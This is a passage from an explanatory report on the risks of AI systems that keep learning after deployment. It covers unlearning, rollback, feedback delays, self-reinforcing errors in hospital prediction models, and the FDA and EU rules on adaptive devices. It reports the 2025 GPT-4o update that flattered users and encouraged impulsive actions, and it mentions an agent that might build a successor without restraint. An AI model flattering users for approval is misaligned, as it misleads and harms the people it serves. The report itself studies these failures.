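There may also be too few mentors. If 100,000 copies each ask one question a day and each answer takes five minutes, the maker needs more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days to answer them. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that has no mentor but can choose to do nothing. Doing nothing gives a reward of zero, while acting gives a reward of at most 1, with no limit on how negative it can be.

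This learner can still make progress if it starts from a familiar situation where acting is known to help, and if rewards change only gradually as situations become less familiar. Suppose acting earns 0.5 in the familiar case, and the reward can fall by at most 0.1 for each unit of distance from it. At a distance of 3, acting earns at least 0.2, so it is safe to try. At a distance of 100, acting could lose 9.5. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm learns only within a trusted region around the familiar case. They also prove that if every situation is far outside what the learner knows, no algorithm can reliably learn when to act. Their results require that doing nothing is always safe, which is true for a system that suggests investments but not for one that controls a ventilator.

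A mentor who gives bad advice undermines the guarantee, because regret only compares the learner with the mentor. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe 5% of the time, a learner with no regret would too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

*BaRe-Mem* (2026) gives an idea of how much bad advice can lower a model's accuracy. In the harder of two test settings, Microsoft's Phi-4 model was right 63.4% of the time on its own. When it could also see other models' advice, it scored 65.8% if none of the advice was misleading and 48.3% if all of it was. A method that tracks how reliable the advisers are kept the score at 65.0% even when all the advice was misleading, by consulting them in 18% of cases instead of 85%. But this tracking relies on finding out which advice was wrong, and if an error is fatal, the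 first victim has already died by then.

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent hands over to a mentor when it is in unfamiliar territory. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it is built to believe that a reward could be as low as −*M*, where *M* is large. If it sees a probability *q* of getting −*M* forever, the most it can expect is

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−*M*) = 1 − (*M* + 1)*q*.

The agent hands over to a mentor when its expected reward falls to −1 or below. With *M* = 999, a 0.2% chance of disaster is enough. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if *M* is large enough, the agent acting on its own will never cause any event that a short computer program can recognise unless a mentor has caused it first.

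The proof therefore doesn't cover harm that the mentors cause. The agent also avoids harmless new actions, and it might build a successor without the same restraint. For now it exists only as mathematics, because no computer can run the exact calculation it uses.

### Undoing what the system learned

Deleting a stored memory is the easiest way to undo learning, but copies of its content may survive. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists search indexes, caches, summaries and other agents' memories among the places where information can persist. If the ward assistant has already written in a weekly summary that high doses are routine, deleting the original note leaves the summary in place.

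Restoring an earlier version of a system helps only if people know how far back to go. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez warns that continual learning makes it harder to tell whether harm came from the original training or from something the system learned later. He suggests requiring detailed logs of what the system learned.

With such logs, engineers could restore the last good version and replay the later data without the harmful part. The replay would be imperfect because users' later messages were partly reactions to the faulty version.

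If the harmful influence is in the weights and engineers want to keep everything else, they need machine unlearning. The strictest standard, exact unlearning, requires the resulting model to have the same probability distribution as one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Engineers can retrain a small model, such as the one that predicts admissions at Perth Children's Hospital. Retraining a large language model from scratch for every correction would be far too expensive, so researchers look for approximate methods.

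It is hard to tell whether an approximate method has worked. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that many benchmarks reward a model just for not revealing the unwanted information, even if the information still influences its other answers. An assistant might refuse to discuss the high-dose rule and still suggest high doses. Xu and colleagues would therefore also test whether the influence can be recovered or returns after later updates, and whether the model's other abilities have survived.

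Checking that a removed influence does not return matters most for continual learners, because a system that keeps interacting with the same users can relearn it. Xu and colleagues reviewed research up to August 2026 and concluded that tests of models do not yet show that an influence is gone from the whole system or will stay gone after further updates.

Teaching the system better behaviour isn't a reliable substitute, since extra safety training barely helped the self-trained model that Shao and colleagues tested. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) explains why a system that still accepts updates may not be correctable. The system may learn a correction as a narrow exception, or give it too little weight to change its behaviour elsewhere.

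### Why rollback can't recall actions

Restoring an earlier version of an AI system changes its later behavior but does not undo actions it has already taken. Suppose an AI purchasing agent learns a bad rule on Monday and orders 500 unneeded pumps on Tuesday. If its engineers restore Sunday's version on Wednesday, the supplier still has the order, and other systems may already have booked warehouse space for the pumps.

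Rollback can cause new harm if the agent's record of its actions is part of the memory that engineers restore. An agent restored to Sunday's version, for example, has no record of Tuesday's orders, so it may place the legitimate ones again or break a promise that the later version made to a customer. Engineers should keep this record separate from what the agent learns, so that a rollback doesn't erase it.

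Designers can make some actions reversible by delaying their effects. A mail server can hold each message for ten minutes, and a database can keep deleted records for a month. People can then easily undo a harm that would otherwise be permanent, as long as somebody notices the mistake before the delay runs out.

### How much extra weight should permanent harm get?

Economists have argued since Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that permanent losses call for more caution than equally large temporary ones. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the argument with a forest that could be cleared for farming. The numbers below are simplified from that example.

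Clearing the forest now is worth 60 in this period and 60 in the next, 120 in total. Leaving it standing is worth 20 in this period. In the next, the standing forest is equally likely to turn out to be worth 180, perhaps because of a valuable plant, or 10. Preserving it for good is therefore worth 20 + 95 = 115 on average, so a simple comparison favours clearing it.

But the owner can also wait, find out what the forest is worth, and clear it only if the value is low. That is worth

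20 + 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 60 = 140.

Waiting is worth 20 more than the best immediate commitment, and this difference is the quasi-option value. The argument holds even if the owner isn't averse to risk, but only if waiting brings information. Otherwise, the owner would do better to clear the forest at once. The OECD warns against adding quasi-option value as a separate benefit when the calculation already includes the choice to wait.

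A buyer can often test a learning system without risking permanent harm. A hospital could run a dosing system for a year, recording its suggestions without showing them to doctors, who would continue to decide doses themselves. This wouldn't show how doctors would respond to the advice, but it could expose dangerous suggestions before they affect a patient.

The extra weight has limits. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

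A stronger objection is that refusing to act can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where cutting emissions means spending money that can't be recovered, but waiting allows irreversible warming. In a hospital, patients a better system would have saved may die during the year of silent testing.

Suppose a learning alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would save three more patients a year than the best retrained version if it works properly. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault, in which case it would save nobody and kill 20 patients before staff switched it off. A year of silent testing would reveal the fault. Over two years, starting now saves 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 20 = 3.4 patients on average, while testing first saves 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. On these numbers, the hospital should start now. Testing first would be better only if the fault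 would kill more than 27 patients.

The answer depends on knowing how many people a fault could kill. A runtime guard that caps each dose, or a small trial on one ward, can help set an upper limit on that number. Without that limit, the hospital can't show that the expected benefit of starting now outweighs the risk.

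## How soon must mistakes show?

The number of people a hidden fault can harm depends on how long it takes to notice and fix. The feedback delay, or the wait to learn whether an action was right, is only part of that time. People also have to collect enough cases to tell a real change from chance, and then repair the system. If a system handles *n* cases a day, the number it handles before the correction is

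exposure = *n* × (days to an outcome + days to detect a change + days to fix it).

Suppose a hospital alert predicts which patients will die within 30 days, and a bad update makes it miss more of them. The hospital treats 200 patients a day, needs five days' worth of cases to notice the change, and takes two days to restore the old version. The faulty alert assesses 200 × (30 + 5 + 2) = 7,400 patients. If the update raised the share of wrong predictions from 1% to 2%, it caused 74 extra mistakes. Halving the repair time would reduce the number of patients assessed by only 200, because 30 of the 37 days are spent waiting for outcomes.

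### How many cases it takes to notice

The five days come from a standard statistical formula, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology explains in NIST's *Sample sizes required*. To detect a change in an error rate from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the number of cases with known outcomes must be at least

*N* = ((*a*√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *b*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀))².

With *a* = 1.96, an unchanged system sets off a false alarm 5% of the time (the significance level). With *b* = 0.84, the test detects a real change 80% of the time (its power). For a rise from 1% to 2%, *N* is 979, or about 1,000 cases. The hospital still has a one in five chance of missing the rise and having to collect more cases.

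Smaller or rarer problems take much longer to detect. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% takes about 80,000 cases, or 400 days at this hospital. Detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 99,000 cases.

Even with instant feedback, some harm will occur before the hospital can detect a fault. If it needs 1,000 cases to detect a doubling of the error rate from 1% to 2%, the faulty version will make about 10 extra mistakes over those cases. If that is too many, the hospital can't rely on monitoring error rates to keep the alert safe.

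Continual learning makes mistakes harder to detect because the cases used to find them should all come from the same version of the system. If the alert updates itself every night, five days of patients come from five versions. By day 37 the alert has changed 37 times, so the fault that the statistics show may have disappeared or become much worse.

### Seconds, weeks and years

The table compares the hospital alert with two other imaginary systems, using the same 1,000 cases for detection.

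| Task | Cases a day | Wait for an outcome | Time to collect 1,000 cases | Time to fix | Cases exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | 200,000 | Seconds | 7 minutes | 2 hours | 17,700 |
| Hospital alert | 200 | 30 days | 5 days | 2 days | 7,400 |
| Loan decisions | 200 | 1 year | 5 days | 2 days | 74,400 |

The code assistant exposes more cases to a mistake than the hospital alert does, but a bad suggestion wastes a moment of a programmer's time, while a missed warning can permanently harm a patient. The code assistant's two-hour repair time is about as long as Cursor Tab's update cycle.

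The bank makes loans for a year before it can learn from the first defaults, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A lending system can meet the "measurable deployment" condition in *Position* even though its reward arrives this late. The bank could instead watch for missed payments in the first few months, but that helps only if they predict later defaults.

Feedback can also slow down as a system becomes more capable. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer, Cursor's coding agent, to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning only every few hours or less often. They expect feedback to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work rather than a single edit.

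### When fast feedback measures the wrong thing

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this reward and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

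The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's staff trained, tested and approved this update, so it was a developer release and not automatic learning. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users tried it and liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release, and it trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision.

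A system that learned automatically from the same ratings could drift in the same direction, without expert testers to raise doubts. The ratings arrive quickly, but they measure whether a user likes an answer. It may take months to learn whether advice to leave a job was good, and the developer may never find out. More ratings would not have solved this problem. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

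Stored memory may add to the problem. OpenAI found cases in which a user's saved memories made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### How a system spoils its own evidence

Even an accurate record of outcomes can mislead if the system has influenced them. Suppose an alert correctly warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, doctors treat her, and she recovers. The hospital's records show a warning without a deterioration, which looks like a false alarm. Researchers call it performative prediction when a prediction influences the outcome it is supposed to predict.

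In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without treatment. An alert flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 80. Without treatment, 40% of the flagged patients would have deteriorated, but the records show that only 20% did. A system that learned from those records would halve its estimate of these patients' risk, and might stop warning doctors about the patients its warnings help most.

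*The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the effect with records from King's College Hospital in London. In these records, a patient's haemoglobin level predicted death within 24 hours no better than chance. Low haemoglobin can be a sign of severe bleeding, but doctors can often treat the cause in time. Age, which doctors cannot treat, was a much better predictor. A system trained on such records may learn to find patients who will die whatever doctors do.

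*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model whose real accuracy stayed constant while doctors acted on more of its warnings. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model's recorded sensitivity was off by about 40%, and the share of warnings that appeared correct was off by about 65%.

What happens after retraining depends on how strongly people respond to the predictions. Suppose 40% of a group would deteriorate without treatment, and a predicted risk of *p* leads to enough treatment to lower that share by *kp*. A model retrained on the results will next predict

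*p*(next) = 40% − *kp*.

With *k* = 0.5, the predictions go from 40% to 20%, then 30%, then 25%, and eventually settle at about 27%. The model then predicts the recorded outcomes correctly but understates the risk these patients would face without treatment. With *k* = 1, the first prediction leads doctors to prevent every case. The next model predicts no risk, so doctors treat nobody and 40% of the patients deteriorate. The predictions then alternate between 40% and zero.

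*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses linear recursions like this one. It cites earlier proofs that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining stabilizes if the model's influence is small. But as the first example shows, a stable prediction can still be the wrong one for deciding whom to treat.

Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital has a machine that adds oxygen to the blood, but uses it only for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't get it, and they die. The retrained model then predicts a survival rate of zero for such patients, even if the machine has improved enough to save some of them.

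Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether such a system is helping. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes models that harm patients while staying accurate, and finds that when a model gets worse at ranking patients by risk, it may be a sign that the model is helping them.

### Errors that reinforce themselves

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when false alarms enter the training data. In its example, a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. Doctors switch the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the prediction looks correct in the record. After enough updates, the model is largely learning to predict its own outputs.

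The researchers simulated this with about 31,000 samples from a Boston hospital database, using a model that predicted death within 48 hours. They trained it on data from 1996 to 1998, then updated it every year and tested each version on the next year's patients, up to 2019. Whenever the model raised a false alarm, they changed the patient's record from survival to death. This is a worst case, in which doctors follow every prediction and every wrongly flagged patient dies.

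The threshold for raising an alarm made a big difference. Choosing it to maximise the F1 score, a common measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, gave a false-positive rate of 19%, while a more cautious threshold gave 9%. The cautious model started with a lower F1 score but performed better on average after 2002, because it added fewer false deaths to the records. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die anyway, a false-positive rate of 19% adds 171 false deaths, more than the real ones, while a rate of 9% adds 81.

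Simple models were also less affected by false records. At a false-positive rate of 20%, a model with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, a basic statistical method, because it was flexible enough to learn the false records in detail. Without the corrupted records, the larger model performed better once it had enough data.

Adam and colleagues point out that a silent trial can't reveal this problem. Doctors don't see the predictions in such a trial, so the predictions can't affect their patients. A hospital that tests a learning system silently for a year would still have to watch for error amplification once doctors start seeing its predictions.

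Their study leaves out correct warnings that prevent the predicted outcome. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated such warnings using records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one experiment, only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death in intensive care. After one retraining, the model's AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 if its predictions had not affected care. Its specificity was 0.27 instead of 0.44, which means 170 more false alarms for every 1,000 survivors. Successful warnings explain only part of the decline, because the simulation also included deaths from neglect among 1% of the patients the model had correctly cleared.

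A follow-up, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect for CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to simulate retraining. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and whether they agreed was associated with what they did next. The estimated loss of AUROC was less than 2% per retraining, but the losses added up over time.

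Colacci and colleagues' estimate is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because they measured how clinicians responded instead of assuming it. But the estimate comes from one hospital where doctors make the decisions. A system that acts by itself would be closer to Adam and colleagues' worst case.

### Updating no faster than the evidence arrives

A system that gets feedback late can wait for each version's results before updating again. The hospital alert would need 35 days to collect 1,000 outcomes, so it should update at most about once every five weeks. The lending system would have to wait a year. At Perth Children's Hospital, monthly retraining did almost as well as weekly retraining, so a delay of a few weeks may do little harm where conditions change as slowly as they did there.

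How a learner uses old data also matters. Adam and colleagues found that frequent updates did no more damage than infrequent ones if the model kept all its earlier data, including the original records from before deployment. When it kept only a moving window of recent data, frequent updates made error amplification much worse. Their earlier paper, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, similarly found that updating a model online was riskier than refitting it on all the data.

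But waiting doesn't remove false records. Adam and colleagues tried several automatic methods for finding them, and on a set of credit data none did better than chance. In the hospital simulation, the most effective remedy was to remove every case the model had flagged and then retrain it, but this also discards many correct records. The researchers suggest asking clinicians for their opinion before and after they see a prediction, for a random sample of patients. That would show how much the model influences clinicians, and engineers could leave out the cases where the predictions look unreliable.

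Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes treatment prevented and correct the statistics accordingly. The correction worked well in simulations. But it requires an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, and nobody can fully verify the assumptions behind that estimate. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient.

### Held-out cases

Operators can test whether learning has made a system worse by leaving a random share of cases to a frozen version. Both groups of cases then face the same season, staff and treatments, so apart from chance, any difference in their outcomes comes from the updates. If the system issues warnings in a hospital, the hospital can compare deaths in the two groups directly, so a warning that saves a life counts in the system's favour.

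Comparing two groups takes more cases than comparing one group with a known rate. To distinguish a death rate of 1% from one of 2%, with the same significance and power as before, the hospital would need about 2,300 patients in each group. At 100 patients a day in each group, reaching that number would take 23 days, and the last outcomes would be known 30 days later.

This comparison shows which version works better, but it doesn't provide clean training data, because doctors also act on the frozen version's warnings. Clean data has to come from patients whose doctors see no risk score from either version. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses holding out such a group, whose members can still receive the same treatments as everyone else. Engineers then retrain the model only on this group's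 data.

Monitoring a model only on patients who happened to go untreated isn't enough. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, who include researchers at the FDA, explain that these patients tend to have low predicted risk. Which patients go untreated also changes as doctors' trust in the model rises or falls, so the monitor can raise false alarms.

### The ethical cost in medicine

If an alert prevents one death for every 1,000 patients, a hospital that treats 73,000 patients a year and withholds it from 10% of them for comparison should expect about seven additional deaths a year. Giving the comparison group a frozen version of the alert would do less harm, since those patients would miss only the gains from later updates, and nobody yet knows whether an untested update is an improvement.

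Chislett and colleagues compare two real systems. Each month, SPARRA estimates how likely people in Scotland are to need emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors treat its score as one factor among many, so withholding it probably does little immediate harm, and a held-out group may be justifiable. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its estimate of a hospital patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Withholding its alerts could lead doctors to miss a life-threatening illness, and the patients are often too ill to give meaningful consent. Chislett and colleagues conclude that a held-out group for this model would grossly violate research ethics, even with consent.

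Requiring consent causes a statistical problem in less urgent settings too. Volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may be less accurate for everyone else. Assigning whole hospitals at random avoids treating patients on the same ward differently, but it makes the quality of care depend on where people live.

The patients who lose most from having no score also lose most from having a wrong one. Chislett and colleagues see three options, each of which violates some ethical principle: leave the model unchanged, update it without a held-out group, or update it with one. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that hospitals should at least consider holding patients out, because in many settings no other method gives comparable results. If the model learns automatically, a fourth option is to turn the learning off until somebody finds an acceptable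 way to check it.

### Independent audits

When outcomes are rare or hard to see, a system's users may not notice that it performs badly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could not have calculated these rates themselves because they see alerts one patient at a time.

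An audit based on recorded outcomes can count a successful warning as a false alarm because treatment prevented the outcome, but that could hardly explain such a poor result. The model could have caught 80% of cases only if treatment had prevented seven of every eight cases it caught.

Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing what happens to patients with and without the system. Logan Ellis and colleagues describe two trials of pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury. In both, the alerts changed how doctors treated patients but did not improve outcomes. In the first trial's non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the group without alerts. A learner rewarded whenever doctors followed its alerts would have counted those changes in treatment as a success.

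## What do the rules for medical devices and medicines factories allow?

The FDA can authorise a medical device together with a list of future changes, and its guidance allows for software that makes those changes itself. Under a draft EU rule for medicines factories, manufacturers should not give any critical task to a model that keeps learning.

### How the FDA came to authorise changes in advance

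The FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A manufacturer generally has to apply again to make a change that affects safety or effectiveness, which is slow and expensive for a company that wants to retrain a model every few months.

In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed an alternative called the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer writes down what it intends to change and how it will test each change, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the device. Congress gave such plans a legal basis on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer doesn't need a new application for a change that is consistent with its authorised plan. The section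 covers all types of device, including those without AI.

The FDA then drafted guidance on plans for AI devices in April 2023 and finalised it in December 2024. It reissued the guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The guidance isn't binding and plans are optional, so a manufacturer can still apply separately for each change.

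### The three parts of a plan

The December 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes three parts in detail, and the 2025 version keeps them:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. The FDA recommends a limited number, each specific enough to test.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance. If an update fails because of something in the plan itself, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the update.
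- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then in combination with the others.

The protocol should compare every new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This helps prevent bio-creep, the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated, but does not prevent all decline. Suppose a model's sensitivity starts at 80%, rises to 88%, then falls to 85% and 82%. If the plan allows a three-point drop, the final version passes both comparisons, although it is six points worse than the best version patients have had.

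The law also limits drift from one product to the next. Most AI devices reach the American market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If that device has changed under a plan, a competitor must compare its product with the version from before the changes. It can compare against the updated version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

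A manufacturer probably needs a new application to make a significant change outside its plan. If it departs from the plan, the FDA can seize its devices or go to court to stop their sale.

### Automatic and local changes

The plan has to state whether people or software will put each change into effect. A change is manual if any step needs human input, review or a decision, so retraining that a person must approve counts as manual. If software carries out every step, the FDA calls the process continuous learning. The plan should also give the expected frequency of updates, which can range from less than once a year to continuous adaptation during use.

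The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic changes but warns that they add complexity. It suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails that define the range of automatic updates". In an FDA webinar for manufacturers (*Final Guidance*, transcript, 2025), agency scientist Nicholas Petrick confirms that the guidance covers continuously learning devices. He encourages companies to discuss such plans with the agency before they apply.

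How well a boundary works depends on what it restricts. A plan for a patient monitor might let the software change only its alarm threshold, and only between 0.6 and 0.8. Engineers could test that whole range before release. Another plan could let the software change all its weights as long as its accuracy stays above 90%. That boundary fails when outcomes arrive late or treatment has altered them, because the software then can't measure its accuracy.

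Plans also distinguish shared changes, which the FDA calls global, from local ones. For local changes, the FDA asks which local conditions justify them. In one of its hypothetical examples, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular disorder, checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes and adverse events, and installs the update only at the hospitals concerned. The plan covers the update if the manufacturer follows the protocol. If the manufacturer has to judge the right answer by a different standard from the protocol's, it probably needs a new application, even though the plan lists the change.

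Every change must keep the device within its intended use, the medical purpose for which the FDA authorised it. The guidance gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original version's. After one retraining, the manufacturer notices that the model can also predict instability before it begins, but can't add a claim about this ability to the product without a new application.

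A system that keeps learning could gain an unplanned ability in the same way, and the example depends on somebody noticing it. If the monitor retrained itself, it might start sounding alarms earlier while its official purpose stayed the same. Nurses used to the old alarms could misread the new ones.

### The lesion-detection example

The FDA's guidance also describes an imaging system packaged with an imaging drug. The software analyses images in real time and highlights lesions that may be cancerous. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to work faster if sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. The table shows how the FDA would treat three later changes.

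| Change | Does the plan cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The retrained model processes images 20% faster and is as accurate as before | Yes | The plan lists this change, and the manufacturer followed the protocol |
| A new version uses data from patients outside the intended population | No | The plan doesn't mention these patients |
| A new version works with a different dose of the drug | No | The plan doesn't mention the new dose, which could affect safety |

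The example leaves the required accuracy blank, so suppose that sensitivity must not fall below 87% and that the retrained model's true sensitivity is 90%. With the formula and error rates used earlier for the hospital alert, the manufacturer would need images of about 920 confirmed cancers to test the first change. Thirty hospitals that each confirm 30 cancers a month could supply 900 in a month.

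A company that releases an update every quarter can manage that. A device that updated itself every night would need 920 new confirmed cancers each day, or would have to reuse old ones until the test became unreliable. So the plan that works well for approved retraining would be very hard to follow for a device that learns this quickly.

The guidance describes six hypothetical devices. In each example, the manufacturer trains or tests the new version before releasing it. None of the examples shows a device that updates itself, so the guidance is much less helpful to a company planning one.

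### Plans in practice

Few manufacturers have used the option so far. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and elsewhere found that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the researchers called this a missed opportunity and couldn't identify what was holding manufacturers back. The figure doesn't show how many of the other manufacturers wanted to change their models.

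The researchers also checked whether the FDA's public databases reported four elements of each plan: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The databases reported all four for 72% of the plans. A hospital that buys a device with one of the other plans may not be able to tell how the manufacturer will test an update.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update made under a plan. The update was to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The manufacturer retrained the model and required it to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. No patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets. The manufacturer also checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular groups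 of patients. Fibresolve stayed locked between releases, so it changed only through approved retraining.

It is less clear whether any authorised device retrains its own model. *AEGIS*, a paper on supervising adaptive medical AI, reports that devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation and that any later change goes through controlled validation. There may be exceptions. The Congressional Research Service counted around 1,450 authorised devices in June 2026, and the FDA does not appear to have authorised any that use generative AI.

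On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices with generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. Neither step replaces the August 2025 guidance.

Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to put monitoring first, but it is the weaker half of the American system. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because such a loss isn't a reportable event. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices after release.

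### An insulin pump that learns from its user

At least one type of authorised device already adapts by itself, though it doesn't retrain a large model. In 2023, the FDA cleared the iLet, an insulin pump made by Beta Bionics for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies produce little or no insulin. The pump uses glucose readings from a sensor to set the insulin dose every five minutes.

The user starts by entering their body weight. From then on, the device learns how much background insulin they need, how strongly to correct high glucose and how much insulin to give for meals. The user only tells the device whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller, and doesn't count carbohydrates.

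For a usual meal, the iLet aims to give about three quarters of the expected insulin at once and the rest as glucose rises. Suppose it gives 6 units at breakfast and has to add 4 more over the next few hours. Breakfast needed 10 units, so over the following days the first dose moves towards 7.5. The device makes this lasting change automatically, so it is a continual learner.

Engineers set fixed rules for how these settings change. The glucose target also stays fixed unless the user raises or lowers it slightly. To avoid overdoses, the device accounts for insulin still active in the body and reduces or stops delivery as glucose falls.

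These limits are weaker than those on the water tank. The pump can stop, but it can't remove insulin it has already delivered, which keeps working for hours. The fallback therefore depends partly on the user noticing low glucose and eating sugar. A full cartridge holds several days' insulin for many users, so the hardware doesn't limit the dose to a safe amount. If the sensor reads too high, the device may give too much insulin and then learn from the faulty readings.

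The Bionic Pancreas Research Group tested the device in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022). For 13 weeks, 219 people used it and 107 continued their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. Average HbA1c, which reflects blood glucose over the previous two to three months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% in the other group. Both groups spent about the same share of time with glucose below 54 milligrams per decilitre, which is dangerously low.

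Severe episodes of low glucose occurred 17.7 times per 100 person-years with the device and 10.8 times without it. Those rates are based on only about 10 and 3 episodes, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase.

The trial followed 219 copies of a learner as each adapted to a different person, which tests of a fixed version can't do. This is close to the trajectory testing Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, with real users. However, the trial provides little evidence about rare harms. Even if none of the 219 users had suffered a particular harm, that harm could still affect up to about 1.4% of users over 13 weeks. The trial also doesn't show how much the learning contributed, since nobody used an iLet with frozen settings.

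Retraining a neural network can change its answer for any patient, including types of patient absent from the new data. The iLet adapts only a few settings, which change one person's doses through rules that engineers wrote and the FDA could examine. The agency cleared the method of learning as part of the device, so the manufacturer doesn't have to treat each new breakfast dose as a modification. That clearance is a good precedent for narrow learners with fast feedback, but it offers little support for letting a general-purpose model rewrite itself while it chooses doses.

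### The draft rule for medicines factories

Medicines factories follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules meant to keep every batch of a drug up to the same standard. In July 2025, European regulators and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, proposed an annex on AI. The draft, *Annex 22*, applies to models in critical applications, which it defines as those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

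The draft accepts only frozen models, which it calls static. It says that models that continuously and automatically learn "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The same restriction applies to models that can give different outputs for identical inputs, and therefore to generative AI and large language models. Factories may use those for less critical work if a qualified person remains responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

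This bans learning for critical tasks but still allows approved retraining. Before using a camera system that rejects cracked vials, for example, a factory would have to show that the system works at least as well as the inspection it replaces. People who had seen the test images should not train the model alone, and the factory should record how often it uses each set of test data. If it later changed the model, the camera or the glass of the vials, it would have to decide whether to retest the system and justify any decision not to.

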